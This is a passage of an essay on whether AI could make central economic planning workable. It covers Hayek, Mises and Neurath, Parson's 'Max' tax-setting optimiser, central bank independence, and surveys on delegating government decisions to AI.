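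Suppose first that the manager can't pass on what she knows about her customers, and that the café is worthless without that knowledge. Headquarters gains nothing from owning the café, because it can't run it without her, and she has less reason to learn about her customers if she doesn't own it. The surplus is larger when the managers own their cafés, which was Hayek's conclusion. More computing power at headquarters doesn't change this.

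Now suppose that AI can record the manager's knowledge and pass it on. Headquarters can then own the cafés and the knowledge together, and it may gain by running both cafés as one business, for example by baking for both in one kitchen. Two numbers matter here. The coordination gain, λ, is how many times more an extra hour of the manager's effort is worth when headquarters directs both cafés instead of one. Local autonomy, α, is the fraction of the hour's value in a single café that she could still obtain without headquarters. Central ownership is certain to produce the larger surplus if

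λ > 1 + 3α.

The 3 comes from the Shapley value, the rule for dividing the proceeds. It pays each party the average of what it would add if the three joined the business in a random order. In half the possible orders, the manager joins before headquarters and must work alone, because the two managers cannot cooperate without headquarters. In a sixth, she joins after headquarters but before the other manager. In the remaining third, she joins last.

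Suppose an extra hour of studying her customers is worth 10 coins when she and headquarters run one café, and α is 0.2, so the hour is worth 2 coins if she works alone. If she owns her café, her reward for the hour includes half of the 2 coins and a sixth of the 10, or about 2.67 coins. If headquarters owns both cafés, she earns nothing alone, but the hour is worth 10λ coins when she works with headquarters. She gets a sixth of that, which is more than 2.67 coins when λ is above 1.6. What she gets when she joins last is the same under either arrangement, so it doesn't affect the comparison.

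Headquarters' incentives are never weaker when it owns both cafés, so central ownership is better whenever λ is above 1.6. It may also be better at a smaller λ if headquarters' own effort matters much more than the managers'. If a manager could do just as well alone (α = 1), the condition becomes λ > 4.

Headquarters must also be able to process what it receives. In a version of the model with N cafés, it can handle only K of them, and only those K bring any coordination gain. If all the managers are alike, central ownership is better whenever

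λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

With 100 cafés and α still at 0.2, λ has to exceed about 1.2 if headquarters can handle all of them, about 2.4 if it can handle only 50, and about 12 if it can handle only 10. AI systems that take in hundreds of pages at once, and look up other records as needed, increase K and so lower the threshold. The formula assumes that coordination multiplies the value of every manager's effort by the same amount, however many cafés headquarters combines, which Brynjolfsson and Hitzig acknowledge is a strong assumption.

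A more serious limitation for a planning AI is that the model covers only ownership and surplus inside production. The three parties choose the ownership arrangement together and share the proceeds. The model has no state, no social welfare function, and no household that goes without shoes because it cannot pay. Even if headquarters should own the cafés, it doesn't follow that a government trying to maximise welfare should own them, or that it would know what to maximise.

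### Walmart and Mrs. Fields

Firms began to centralise decisions in this way long before modern AI. In the 1980s Mrs. Fields, an American cookie chain, used a computer system to tell each shop when to mix dough, which cookies to emphasise, whether to call in extra staff and when to hand out free samples. Its co-founder, Debbi Fields, said the manager's responsibility was "to execute the plan – not to plan." From 1987 Walmart linked its stores by satellite to its headquarters in Bentonville, Arkansas, where staff could see each product's sales as they happened. Those staff, not the store managers, decided what each store would stock and how much of it.

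Brynjolfsson and Hitzig add that the four largest firms' share of all American retailing rose from less than 15 percent in the 1970s to over 40 percent. They also mention Project Vend, an experiment in which the AI company Anthropic let a language model run a small shop. The shop did not make a profit, and the model made some comically bad choices, though a later model might do better.

The two company histories are good evidence that a headquarters can collect and use much of what shop managers used to keep in their heads. The retail figures are weaker evidence, because large chains can also grow by buying rivals or bargaining harder with suppliers. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig say only that the trends are consistent with their model.

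In their 2019 book *The People's Republic of Walmart*, Leigh Phillips and Michal Rozworski draw the bolder conclusion that the largest corporations are a foundation for a socialist economy. They are right that goods inside a company like Walmart move because someone orders them to, and that this works on an enormous scale. But Mises had already answered this kind of argument in 1920, when he wrote that the branches of a large firm can keep meaningful accounts because markets outside the firm set prices for the labour and materials they use. Walmart knows what a lorry costs because other companies buy lorries too, and it finds out that it has stocked the wrong goods when customers shop elsewhere. Shadow prices might replace those outside prices, but Walmart has never had to use them that way.

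Brynjolfsson and Hitzig concede several reasons why decisions might stay dispersed. Machine learning can fail on rare cases because there is little data on them. A distant controller may react too slowly for some financial trading, where milliseconds count. People may want a human judge even when a machine would do as well, and privacy laws may stop anyone from pooling the data. If AI lets headquarters pass its expertise to the cafés, local ownership may also become workable where it wasn't before. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect the technical limits to affect a shrinking share of the economy as AI improves.

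They also say that local decisions may do better during periods of innovation. This is their most important concession, because Hayek's later argument is about innovation.

### Products nobody has asked for

In his 1968 lecture, Hayek said that if anyone knew all the facts that economic theory takes as given, competition would be a very wasteful way of adjusting to them. He thought competition's real use was to discover facts. Lavoie, in *Rivalry and Central Planning* (1985), likewise stressed that markets generate knowledge as well as pass it on.

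The economist Israel Kirzner was interested in how people notice opportunities. In a story of his that Cosmos Institute retells, a mother pays a travelling salesman five dollars for a toy that calms her teething child. She then sees that it is only marbles in a plastic container, a toy she could have made in her own kitchen for less than a dollar. She already had every fact she needed, but it had not occurred to her to use them. A planner with complete data on every kitchen in the country could miss the same kind of opportunity.

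The essay's other example is the Sony Walkman. Sony's surveys consistently suggested that people did not want a tape player that couldn't record. Sony co-founder Akio Morita launched one anyway in 1979. An AI that had learned only from the surveys would presumably have advised against it.

Boettke and Candela make this argument against Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, who predicted that big data would make a planned economy possible. Conversable Economist's *Will AI Make a Planned Economy Feasible* (2023) quotes their reply that anyone who assumes perfect knowledge and unchanging conditions has solved the problem "by hypothesis". They call the market a social learning process. Zou (2025), in *AI, Central Planning, and Hayek's Knowledge Problem*, applies a similar argument to Brynjolfsson and Hitzig. He says AI can predict, but "prediction is not discovery." He accepts that AI strengthens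 the case for some kinds of planning, such as logistics, but thinks planning works best inside a competitive economy.

They are right that computing cannot replace market trials. An AI might propose better products, and could have saved the mother four dollars by suggesting the marbles. But to find out whether people will pay for a tape player that can't record, someone has to make some and offer them for sale.

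Public enterprises could also run such trials. Morita made his bet by overruling his own company, and the head of a public enterprise could have done the same with the kind of experimental budget that Cockshott and Cottrell propose. The economist Robert Murphy has argued that planners would have to consider infinitely many possible products, including holidays on Mars. Dapprich and Greenwood repeat the sensible answer that entrepreneurs don't consider infinitely many products either.

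The main advantage of a market is that it lets more people try their ideas. Anyone who could raise the money in 1979 could launch a tape player without Sony's approval. If there is only one budget for experiments, someone has to approve each of them, and an idea that looks foolish to that person never gets a trial. The planner could divide the budget among rival committees or give some of it out by lottery, which would copy the feature of markets that Hayek most admired.

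*Competition as an Ambiguous Discovery Procedure* (2013) points out that rapid innovation does not prove that free markets serve the common good, because its consequences are unpredictable. For example, a firm may discover a cheaper dye that kills more fish.

Other objections would remain even if AI became good at discovery. Those Zou lists include surveillance and the danger that people will game whatever the planner measures. Acemoglu raised a separate worry in 2023 about centralising information at all. To know what every household bought and how fast every cobbler worked, a planner would have to watch people closely, and many would object to that however good the plan was.

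### Definitions and evidence

Some of these claims are true by definition. Mises used "socialism" to mean an economy without trade in machines and materials, and he thought of prices as arising from trade, so a socialist economy has no prices for machines. Zou's statement that simulated prices are not market prices is also true by definition. Boettke and Candela, as Dapprich and Greenwood describe them, reserve "knowledge" for what the market process generates and call the rest "information". By that definition, a planner that made exactly the right number of shoes would still have no economic knowledge.

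To show that planning would go badly, each of them also needs the empirical claim that the planner's substitute would guide production worse than the knowledge markets use. Researchers can directly study how much of a shop manager's knowledge a headquarters can acquire, and the evidence from Walmart and Mrs. Fields suggests that it can often acquire a lot. Whether people would report honestly to a planner is also a factual question, and planned economies provide a long record of evidence on it.

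The claim about discovery is much harder to test. Hayek argued in a lecture, which Beck paraphrases in *Competition As A Discovery Procedure*, that competition is important only when its outcomes are unpredictable. So nobody can list the products that competition would discover over the next ten years and count how many a planner misses. Researchers can compare whole economies over long periods, but those economies also differ in wealth, war and government.

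Cosmos Institute thinks the burden of proof should fall on the planners, because a society that dismantles its price system cannot undo the decision. This argument is reasonable against an AI that sets every quantity in the economy, but much less persuasive against one that only taxes dye, because trade and competition would remain in place.

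## The case for letting an optimiser set policy in place of politicians

In *Max*, Parson (2020) imagines something close to an AI that taxes dye and leaves trade alone, but for a whole economy. His thought experiment is the most developed design of this kind. He gives his AI unlimited computing power so that he can ask what would still go wrong, but not unlimited data, which he considers the weakest part of such a system. People in his imagined economy still choose what to buy, work and have limited budgets. Humans or other AI systems still manage firms.

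### Three versions of Max

Quantity Max sets what every firm will receive and what it must deliver. A shoe workshop gets its hides on Monday and owes a certain number of pairs by Friday, and because computing is unlimited, all the quantities match. Parson still rejects this version because of what economists call an agency problem, which faster computers do not remove. A manager who meets her quota can still use thinner leather, sell a few hides on the side, mistreat her staff or tip waste into the river, and she knows things about her workshop that Max does not. Max could issue tighter instructions, but managers can use any discretion they have left for their own ends, and there is little point in employing managers who have none.

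Price Max sets the price of everything firms buy and sell, and firms make all other decisions. A manager who finds a way to waste less leather now keeps the savings, so she has a reason to look. But setting the right prices requires the knowledge Hayek thought no authority could collect. Parson thinks sensors and company records may now supply most of it, though he admits his optimism about tacit knowledge is open to challenge. Even if Max set every price correctly, it would only reproduce the prices the market was already producing. Parson compares Max at this stage to the character in a Jorge Luis Borges story who independently writes *Don Quixote*.

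Pigovian Max, the version he prefers, lets buyers and sellers agree on a price and then adds a tax or subsidy to each transaction. It is named after the economist Arthur Pigou, who proposed taxing activities according to the harm they do to others. Buyers would see the adjustment on a phone or a price display before buying, much as they see a sales tax now.

### A tax on fertiliser

Suppose a bag of fertiliser costs 10 coins to make and sells for 10, and some of it washes into a river and does 3 coins' worth of harm to people downstream. As with the dye, a tax of 3 coins stops only the purchases that do more harm than good. A farmer who expects the bag to add 15 coins to his harvest still buys it, but one who expects it to add 12 does not.

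A government could impose that tax without any AI. Max has an advantage when the harm varies between buyers. Suppose the farmer who values the bag at 12 lives by the river, and another, who values it at 11, lives on a dry hill from which nothing reaches the water. A government that cannot tell them apart might tax every bag at the average harm, 1.5 coins.

| Tax | Riverside farmer | Hill farmer | Total gain |
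|---|---|---|---|
| None | Buys: 12 − 10 − 3 = −1 | Buys: 11 − 10 = 1 | 0 |
| 1.5 on every bag | Buys: −1 | Doesn't buy: 0 | −1 |
| 3 by the river, none on the hill | Doesn't buy: 0 | Buys: 1 | 1 |

The totals leave out the tax revenue because it only moves coins from the farmers to the treasury. In this example, the average tax is worse than no tax because it deters the wrong farmer.

The hill farmer could spoil the scheme by buying a second bag for 10 and selling it to her neighbour for 11.50. Parson accepts that Max would need to suppress black markets, because trades outside its authority could undo its adjustments.

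Max also has to estimate the harm correctly. If the true harm were 1 coin, the riverside farmer ought to buy the bag, but a tax of 3 would stop him. Governments already estimate such values from surveys and from people's behaviour. Parson calls these methods crude and is confident that Max could improve on them, since at worst it could copy them. That seems right for the river's chemistry, but it is less obvious for how much the people downstream mind losing their fish, because a rich angler can offer more coins to save the river than a poor fisherman who needs it more.

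### Monopoly profits and painless taxes

Parson claims two more gains for Max. The first is that it could remove rents, the extra profits that firms earn from market power. A firm may keep rivals out through patents, exclusive contracts or friends in government, and a regulator can't anticipate every method. Max would instead look for the extra profit and adjust the firm's prices until it disappeared. The firm would then have no reason to spend money on keeping rivals out.

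For this to work, Max must be able to tell a rent from a reward for taking risks. Suppose a firm spends 10 coins developing each of ten products and nine of them fail. The tenth has to bring in 100 coins for the firm to break even, but on its own it appears to make a profit of 90. If Max takes most of that, nobody will pay for the next ten attempts. Parson recognises that the line between normal returns and rents depends on how risky the business is. He suggests that Max could pay inventors through prizes or premiums, but it would then have to judge what each invention was worth.

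The other gain is that taxes could distort the economy less. Suppose a customer would pay up to 10 coins for a hat and the hatter would accept 9. An ordinary sales tax of 2 coins prevents the sale, so the treasury gets nothing. If Max knew both figures, it could take half a coin and the sale would still go ahead. In principle, it could tax every transaction this way without preventing any.

The customer and the hatter both have good reason to hide those figures. The hatter would also have less reason to look for a method that let her accept 7 coins instead of 9, because Max would have more surplus to tax. Parson makes the claim only under additional assumptions, and one of them would have to be that people keep looking for improvements when Max takes a share of the benefit. He also warns that an AI that can set a different price for each person could become a tool of tyranny.

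He explores the idea without advocating it. He says he began with no view on whether Max would be good for people and came to think it could be good or bad, depending on its design. He doubts that any country would adopt Max by open political choice except in a severe crisis.

He thinks four numbers might define most of Max's goal: how strongly to favour people who are worse off, the discount rate, how cautious to be about risk, and how much weight to give material consumption against things like a clean environment. He suggests a legislature could debate these numbers, write them into law and revise them from time to time. Politicians would still control the goal but would give up much of their say in how to reach it.

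### The administration of things

The hope that expert management might replace politics is older than computers. In 1819 the French social theorist Henri de Saint-Simon asked his readers to imagine that France had lost its three thousand best scientists, artists and craftsmen. He wrote that this would ruin the country, while losing thirty thousand princes, ministers, bishops and rich landowners would cause only sentimental grief. Friedrich Engels credited Saint-Simon with the idea that rule over people would turn into the "administration of things", and in 1878 predicted that this would happen under socialism. Engels expected the state to wither away because class conflict would have ended. An AI planner would have the harder task of administering things while people still disagreed about them.

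Modern arguments for taking decisions away from politicians start from the fact that one vote hardly ever decides an election, so a voter who spends a month studying trade policy gains almost nothing by it. The economist Bryan Caplan argued in *The Myth of the Rational Voter* (2007) that voters' mistakes are systematic, so they do not cancel out in a large electorate as random mistakes would. Comparing a 1996 survey of 1,510 Americans with one of 250 economists, he found that the public was consistently more suspicious of markets, foreign trade and labour-saving technology. The philosopher Jason Brennan, in *Against Democracy* (2016), proposed giving better-informed citizens more political power. One of his suggestions is to test voters' knowledge and estimate statistically how the same public would have voted if everyone had been well informed.

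Lobbying gives small groups an advantage over large ones, as the economist Mancur Olson explained in 1965. Suppose a tariff on shoes costs a million households 2 coins each and earns ten shoemakers 150,000 coins each. The country loses half a million coins overall, but no household will campaign against the tariff to save 2 coins, and every shoemaker will be willing to hire a lobbyist to defend it.

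Elections also reward quick results. The political scientists Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra (2009) found that American voters rewarded the president's party for federal spending on natural disaster relief but not on preparation, even though a dollar of preparation prevented an estimated 15 dollars of later damage.

The evidence on disasters is the most persuasive of these, because most people would agree that preventing a flood is better than paying for repairs. Caplan's comparison depends on economists being right, and his own remedy was to leave more decisions to markets. None of these arguments shows that an AI would be free of the same pressures. A planner would probably spend more on flood defences, but only if the legislature set a low discount rate in law and kept it there.

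Lobbyists would also have a new target. Parson calls setting Max's objective function a concentrated opportunity for rent-seeking "that overwhelms all others". A shoemaker who wants a tariff would gain little from lobbying over four broad numbers, which is one reason Parson likes them. But getting from those numbers to the tax on a pair of shoes takes many technical steps that few outsiders could follow, and the shoemaker's lobbyist would try to influence those instead.

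### Promises that governments have reason to break

The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott made a different argument in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), one that does not depend on voters or politicians being foolish. In one of their examples, the government would prefer that nobody built houses on a flood plain, so it announces that it will never pay for dams to protect them. If people build there anyway, the government's best option is then to build the dams. People foresee this, so they build the houses.

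They applied the same reasoning to inflation. Suppose a government wants to keep the following score as low as possible:

score = π² + 4u

where π is inflation and u is unemployment, both in percent. Unemployment is 6 percent when inflation turns out as people expected. It falls by one point for each point of unexpected inflation, because employers agreed wages in advance and those wages are now cheaper in real terms.

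If the government promises zero inflation, people believe it and it keeps its word, the score is 0 + 24 = 24. But once people have agreed their wages, the government can lower the score by creating 2 percent inflation, which cuts unemployment to 4 percent and brings the score to 4 + 16 = 20. People learn to expect 2 percent inflation, and unemployment then returns to 6 percent, making the score 4 + 24 = 28. If the government went back to zero inflation while people still expected 2 percent, unemployment would rise to 8 percent and the score to 32. The government therefore stays at 28, although it could have had 24 if people had believed its promise.

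The government in Kydland and Prescott's example fails because it chooses the best available action each time, not because it wants to win an election. They assumed that everyone agreed on the objective and that the policymaker knew what its actions would do. Supporters of an AI policymaker sometimes cite the example because a machine doesn't have to win elections, but an optimiser that recalculated its policy every morning would fail in the same way.

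A promise is believable when the person who made it can't go back on it. An AI's promise to keep a policy would be believable only if neither the AI nor anybody in charge of it could easily change the policy, but a society that had given its AI the wrong goal would badly want to change the policy.

### What central banks show

Independent central banks are the main precedent for taking economic policy away from politicians, and governments created many of them partly to make promises about inflation believable. In Britain the government sets the inflation target, now 2 percent a year, and since 1997 the Bank of England has set interest rates to meet it. Guy Debelle and Stanley Fischer (1994) distinguished between independence over goals and independence over instruments. The Bank has only the second kind, since it can choose the interest rate but not the target. If inflation misses the target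 by more than one percentage point, the Bank's governor has to explain why in an open letter to the finance minister. A Max that pursued four numbers set by a legislature would have similarly limited independence, but over far more of the economy.

Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers (1993) compared 16 rich countries between 1955 and 1988. Inflation averaged about 3 percent a year in Germany and Switzerland, which had the most independent central banks, and about 8 percent in Spain and New Zealand, which had some of the least independent. Countries with independent banks did not have slower growth or higher unemployment. However, Alex Cukierman, Steven Webb and Bilin Neyapti (1992) studied 72 countries and found that legal independence was associated with lower inflation only in the industrial ones. In developing countries, inflation was more closely related to how often the head of the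 central bank was replaced. The economist Adam Posen suggested instead that a powerful financial sector opposed to inflation tends to produce both low inflation and an independent bank.

More recent experience is also mixed. Turkey's president dismissed three central bank governors between 2019 and 2021, and inflation passed 80 percent in 2022. But inflation also passed 9 percent in the United States and 10 percent in the euro area that year, even though their central banks are independent. Energy prices and disrupted supplies explain part of that. Independence probably helps governments resist the temptation that Kydland and Prescott described, but the evidence doesn't show that experts run economies better in general.

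Inflation is also an unusually easy goal to delegate. Statisticians publish it every month, so anyone can see whether the central bank has missed its target, and hardly anyone wants it to be high. There is no such monthly figure for a society's welfare, and people disagree about what one should include. Raising interest rates hurts borrowers and helps savers, but a central bank can leave it to the elected government to compensate the losers through taxes and benefits. A planner that also set taxes and benefits would have to decide on that compensation itself.

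Some economists would still extend the precedent. In 1997 Alan Blinder, a recent vice-chair of the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, suggested that Congress could choose the broad aims of tax policy and leave the details to an independent body. His proposal is much closer to Max than the Bank of England is. It would be easier to defend if the broad aims largely determined the details. But if each detail required a new judgement about who deserved what, the independent body would be setting the aims too.

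Even a central bank's narrower job may be hard to automate. Fernández-Villaverde (2020), in *Simple Rules for a Complex World with Artificial Intelligence*, doubted that a neural network could ever replace the committee that sets American interest rates. Reliable figures for output, consumption and investment began in 1947, which gave him 292 quarterly observations, and he estimated that training a complex network takes about ten million. The economy has also changed so much that economists often discard data from before the early 1980s. The comparison is less persuasive now, because his figure is for a network that learns from labelled examples, and newer systems also draw on what they learned from an enormous amount of text. His other main objection has held up better. People change their behaviour when policy changes, so data from the old policy can mislead a machine about the effects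 of a new one. The more an AI's policy differed from anything a committee had tried, the less its data would help it predict the results.

### What people say they want

In some polls, surprisingly many people are willing to hand power to AI. For *41% of Young Voters Would Give Artificial Intelligence Government Power*, Rasmussen Reports asked 1,496 likely American voters aged 18 to 39 about a proposal to take power away from most human lawmakers and give an advanced AI system control of most public policy decisions. In the interviews, held from 31 October to 2 November 2025, 41 percent supported the proposal, 49 percent opposed it and 10 percent were unsure. The Heartland Institute, a free-market think tank that sponsored the poll, presented the result as a warning.

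Other questions get very different answers. The Collective Intelligence Project questioned 1,103 people in 69 countries for the ninth round of its Global Dialogues surveys. It recruited them online and two-thirds were under 35, so they do not represent the world's population. About 37 percent agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their elected representatives. But when asked how they would most like their community to make decisions, only 3.7 percent chose an AI deciding for them. Half wanted to decide for themselves, with an AI helping them understand the issues. Asked to assume that AI decides more accurately than humans, 66 percent still said it should never decide the rules everyone lives under.

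CIP's *Democracy and AI*, a review of its year, gives a higher figure, reporting that 58 percent agreed AI could make better decisions than local elected representatives. This is probably a mistake, because CIP's other reports put that share at around 37 percent, and its *2025 Global Dialogues Index* gives 58 percent as the share who trust AI chatbots more than elected representatives. Trusting a chatbot more than a politician also does not mean wanting it to govern.

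The best-known European survey on replacing politicians with an algorithm was published in 2021 by IE University in Spain. Of the 2,769 people surveyed, 51 percent supported reducing the number of national parliamentarians and giving those seats to an algorithm, according to The Next Web's *Majority of Europeans would replace government with AI*. That would leave a smaller human parliament in place. Support ranged from 66 percent in Spain, according to Proto Thema's *Most Europeans want MPs to be replaced by algorithms survey shows* (2021), to 31 percent in Britain, according to IE University's *1 in 2 Europeans want to replace national MPs with robots*.

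IE University's *European Tech Insights 2025* (2025) surveyed 3,010 adults in ten countries that October. It did not repeat the question, but it asked whether they would prefer "a human boss who sometimes makes mistakes or an AI boss who is flawless", and 90 percent chose the human. Four in five would not let an AI manage their own savings and investments. Choosing a boss is different from choosing a parliament, but it is hard to see why people who would not trust an AI with their savings would be happier to give it control of the national budget.

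Support for AI in policymaking is generally higher when a human keeps the final say. Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara surveyed 990 people in Britain and 2,117 in Japan. More people in both countries accepted AI that helps members of parliament than AI that decides instead of them. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which more than 60 percent of respondents said they would approve of a system that gave AI a quarter of the weight in decisions and politicians the rest.

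People can want to keep the decision for themselves without thinking the AI would decide badly. One explanation CIP put to its participants was that humans should decide because they live with the consequences, whereas the AI "is not affected at all." At least 45 percent of every demographic group agreed with this explanation.

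## The case that economic goals cannot be settled by calculation

Parson suggested that a legislature could write most of Max's goal into law as four numbers. Otto Neurath and Hayek would both have doubted that any set of numbers could express that much of the goal, though Neurath, an Austrian socialist, wanted a central authority to plan the whole economy and Hayek spent much of his career arguing that none should. They thought people want too many different things from an economy for one scale to rank every plan. If they were right, a planner with perfect data and unlimited computing power still could not calculate which plan to choose.

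### Three best plans for one town

The problem already appears in the town that makes bread and coats from 100 hours of labour and 180 units of power a day. The linear programme used assumed weights of 2 points for each batch of bread and 3 for each coat. Suppose those weights change while the town's technology stays the same.

| Points for bread and coats | Best plan | Value of an extra hour of labour | Value of an extra unit of power |
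|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | 40 bread, 30 coats | 1.25 | 0.25 |
| 4 and 1 | 60 bread, no coats | 0 | 1.33 |
| 1 and 3 | no bread, 50 coats | 1.50 | 0 |

Each plan is provably the best for its weights, and the data about labour and power give no reason to prefer one row over another. Shadow prices cannot help the planner choose, because they depend on the weights too. In the second row, for example, an extra hour of labour is worth nothing because the plan already leaves 40 hours idle.

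The residents don't have to agree on exact weights, however. The first plan is best whenever a batch of bread counts for more than half a coat and less than one and a half coats. Someone who values a batch at 0.6 of a coat would choose the same plan as someone who values it at 1.4 coats.

### Food, housing and health

During the First World War, Neurath headed a section of Austria's Scientific Committee for War Economy. Mises briefly and reluctantly helped him there, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Economy*. Neurath saw governments supply armies by planning quantities of actual goods, and he concluded that a peacetime economy could do without money in the same way. Unlike Cockshott and Cottrell, he also rejected hours of labour as a unit.

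Neurath's main complaint about money was that it leaves so much out. *Inventory of the Standard of Living* points out that a worker's income doesn't measure illness, exhaustion or free time, or things nobody can buy individually, such as the use of a public park. He would therefore have objected to the second row of the table. The formula gives no points for the 40 idle hours, but the people who had them off might value them more than anything else in the plan.

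Neurath proposed describing each group's life by a "silhouette", with a separate measure for each part of it. In his example, person A has three units of food, one of housing and three of health, while person B has two of food, three of housing and one of health. Adding these up would put A ahead by 7 to 6. But if a statistician measured housing in units half the size, A would have two and B six, and B would be ahead by 9 to 8 although neither life had changed. Neurath wrote that science had so far found no general unit that would avoid this problem.

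Future generations make the comparison even harder. In 1928 Neurath asked whether a society should save coal by working its people harder. The answer depends partly on whether water or solar power will replace coal, which a good forecaster could estimate. It also depends on how much strain on today's workers is acceptable to keep people warm a century from now, which a planner cannot learn from any forecast.

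Otto Neurath thought planners should draw up several complete plans in physical terms and that people should judge each plan directly, as a whole. If reasons could not settle the choice, he preferred tossing a coin to pretending that a formula had decided, which he called "pseudorationality". His method lets people see effects such as illness and idle hours, but somebody must first narrow millions of possible plans down to a few, and whoever does this has a lot of influence over the result.

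### Agreeing to travel without a destination

Hayek made a more political argument in *The Road to Serfdom* (1944). He wrote that people can easily agree on a plan for the "general welfare" because the phrase doesn't commit them to anything. But whoever draws up the plan must choose between more coats and a new clinic, and make countless similar choices. Hayek said this would require a "complete ethical code" that ranked every need of every person. No society has such a code, and people rarely notice, because in a market each household can spend its own money without agreeing with its neighbours about what matters.

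Hayek compared a country that votes for planning without agreeing on its goals to people who commit to a journey together before deciding where to go. Most of them may end up somewhere they never wanted to be. Parliament could have a majority for planning but none for any particular plan. Voting on the plan piece by piece would not work either. The bread-and-coats town, for example, might be making 40 batches of bread and 30 coats. If its council votes in the morning for more bread and in the afternoon for more coats, it has voted for a combination the town cannot produce. Hayek expected parliaments to hand the job to experts, who would impose their own preferences because only they would know which goals were in conflict.

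AI weakens part of this argument. Hayek said that no mind could take in more than a tiny fraction of everyone's needs, which is true of human minds but may not be true of a large computer. An AI could also explain to members of parliament which goals conflict and by how much, so they would depend less on experts, but it could not make them agree.

Hayek also overestimated how quickly planning would spread. He thought a state that directly controlled more than half the national income would indirectly control almost everything, and he gave the example of Germany in 1928, where the share was 53 percent. French public spending has been above half of national output for decades, and people in France still choose their own jobs and homes. The comparison is imperfect because much of that spending goes on pensions and benefits, which people spend as they like. But it suggests that a society can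 make many collective decisions without a complete ethical code.

Even Mises accepted that money cannot measure everything, and gave the example of a waterfall whose beauty a power scheme would spoil. Greenwood (2006), in *Commensurability and beyond*, argues that Mises's case against socialism left room for such values, and that he needed a common unit only for comparing the resources used in production. Mises could use prices to find the cheapest way to generate electricity, but he would still have to decide whether to sacrifice the waterfall.

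### Hard to compare, or not comparable

Value pluralism is the view that several things are good in themselves and that none of them can be reduced to another. Health and free time are plausible examples. Values are incommensurable if they cannot all be measured on one scale, but people can often still compare them. Almost anyone would give up a minute of free time to cure a child of pneumonia, without first measuring both in the same unit.

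Some philosophers make the stronger claim that certain options are not comparable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. Suppose the town can open a clinic or shorten everyone's working day by an hour, and a resident who has thought about it finds neither option better. If she thought they were equally good, any small improvement to one would make her prefer it. Now suppose the clinic would also open for one extra afternoon a year. If she still finds neither option better, she cannot have thought they were equal. Joseph Raz and Ruth Chang have both used arguments of this kind.

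The options may only be hard to compare. If so, one of them is better, but the resident doesn't yet know how many illnesses the clinic would prevent, or hasn't properly imagined what she would do with the extra hour. A planning AI could be very useful here. But if the options are not comparable, there is no answer to find, and even a perfect forecast would leave her undecided. (Chang herself thinks such options can be "on a par", a fourth way of comparing them besides better, worse and equal.) The resident cannot easily tell which situation she is in, since both feel like indecision. If she collects more information and is still undecided, the options may not be comparable, or she may just need more information.

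An objective function cannot represent incomparable options, because any two scores are either equal or one is higher. A planner could avoid this by using the computer only to reject wasteful plans, such as any that yields less bread and fewer coats than another. That would leave a range of plans, from all bread to all coats, for people to choose from.

### Benanav's investment boards

In two 2025 essays, Aaron Benanav proposes institutions for making that choice, in what he calls a "multi-criterial economy". He argues that capitalism pursues profit, Soviet-style socialism pursued gross output, and neither is acceptable as a single goal. *Socialism After AI*, in The Ideas Letter, summarises his scheme. People receive credits that they can spend only on consumption, and firms use a separate currency, "points", for production and investment. Firms still compete in markets, but they cannot keep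 their earnings to invest as they please. Investment boards distribute the points, weighing efficiency against goals such as sustainability, care and free time. Benanav (2026), in *Beyond capitalism*, describes the boards as democratically elected.

The boards would use a public modelling system called the Data Matrix to work out what would follow if, for example, the country built a certain number of homes while cutting emissions at a certain pace. An AI could do this work without choosing the goals.

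Benanav (2025), in *Constructing a Socialist Investment Function*, does not expect the boards to agree on a ranking of values. He compares his proposal to one by the economist Pat Devine, who wanted the people affected by an investment to negotiate over it, but says he prefers procedures that still work when disagreement is permanent. This is a reasonable answer to Hayek, because a board can pass this year's budget without permanently settling what care is worth, as parliaments do now.

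Evgeny Morozov, who writes about the politics of technology, objected that these boards would leave no room for values people discover as they work. His example in *Socialism After AI* is AI. Nobody voted to make talking to chatbots part of everyday life, and students and teachers are working out what counts as cheating while using chatbots. A board that had set its criteria for educational software beforehand would have relied on an idea of cheating that the software was about to change.

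Benanav replied that his framework never required a society to determine its values in advance, and that people would revise them as they saw the consequences of their decisions. In his answer, also in The Ideas Letter, Morozov grants that the original essays say values change, but complains that they never explain how a discovery made at work would reach the boards. Firms could learn from one another which trade-offs succeed, but they would still choose among values already on the list.

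Benanav could meet much of this objection by adding a procedure for proposing new criteria. If bakers on shorter shifts discover that they value having time to train apprentices, they could ask the board to count training. Morozov would prefer many city and cooperative projects that try out different ways of living with technology, but somebody would still have to divide a budget among them.

### $14.2 million

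Defenders of calculation can reply that budgets already put weights on incommensurable values, even if nobody writes them down. Suppose the bread-and-coats council refuses to compare the two goods and orders at least 50 batches of bread because people have to eat. The town can then make at most 15 coats, and at that point each extra batch of bread means making one and a half fewer coats. By requiring the fiftieth batch but not a fifty-first, the council implicitly weights a batch at one and a half coats, since it treats the fiftieth as worth at least that much and the fifty-first as worth no more.

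Governments make the same kind of choice about deaths. Many use the value of a statistical life, which is the amount people will pay for a small reduction in the risk of dying, scaled up to one death. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission gives an example in its *Notice of Availability of Final Guidance for Estimating Value per Statistical Life* (2024). If 10,000 people would each pay $900 to lower their risk of dying that year by 0.01 percentage points, together they would pay $9 million to prevent one expected death. The figure does not measure the value of any particular person's life.

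The US Department of Transportation currently values preventing one death at $14.2 million, according to its *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), whose table now runs to 2025. The department also puts a value on travel time. Suppose a lower speed limit would prevent one death a year and add a million hours a year to drivers' journeys. With the official figure, the lower limit is worthwhile only if an hour is worth less than $14.20. An official still has to set a speed limit even if they refuse to compare lives with hours.

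In January 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency said it would stop putting a money value on the deaths and illnesses that its limits on fine particles and ozone prevent, because the estimates suggested more certainty than it had. Critics said this valued lives at zero. A spokesperson replied that "dollars and cents don't define their worth", as Lubin reports in *Trump team accused of lowering the value of a human life*. Neurath might have said the same, but he would also have stopped counting the industry's costs in money, which the agency continued to do. Mondaq's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026) points out that the Clean Air Act never required the agency to weigh costs against a money value for health, so the critics' "zero" is an exaggeration. But outsiders now have more difficulty checking how much the agency thinks preventing a death is worth.

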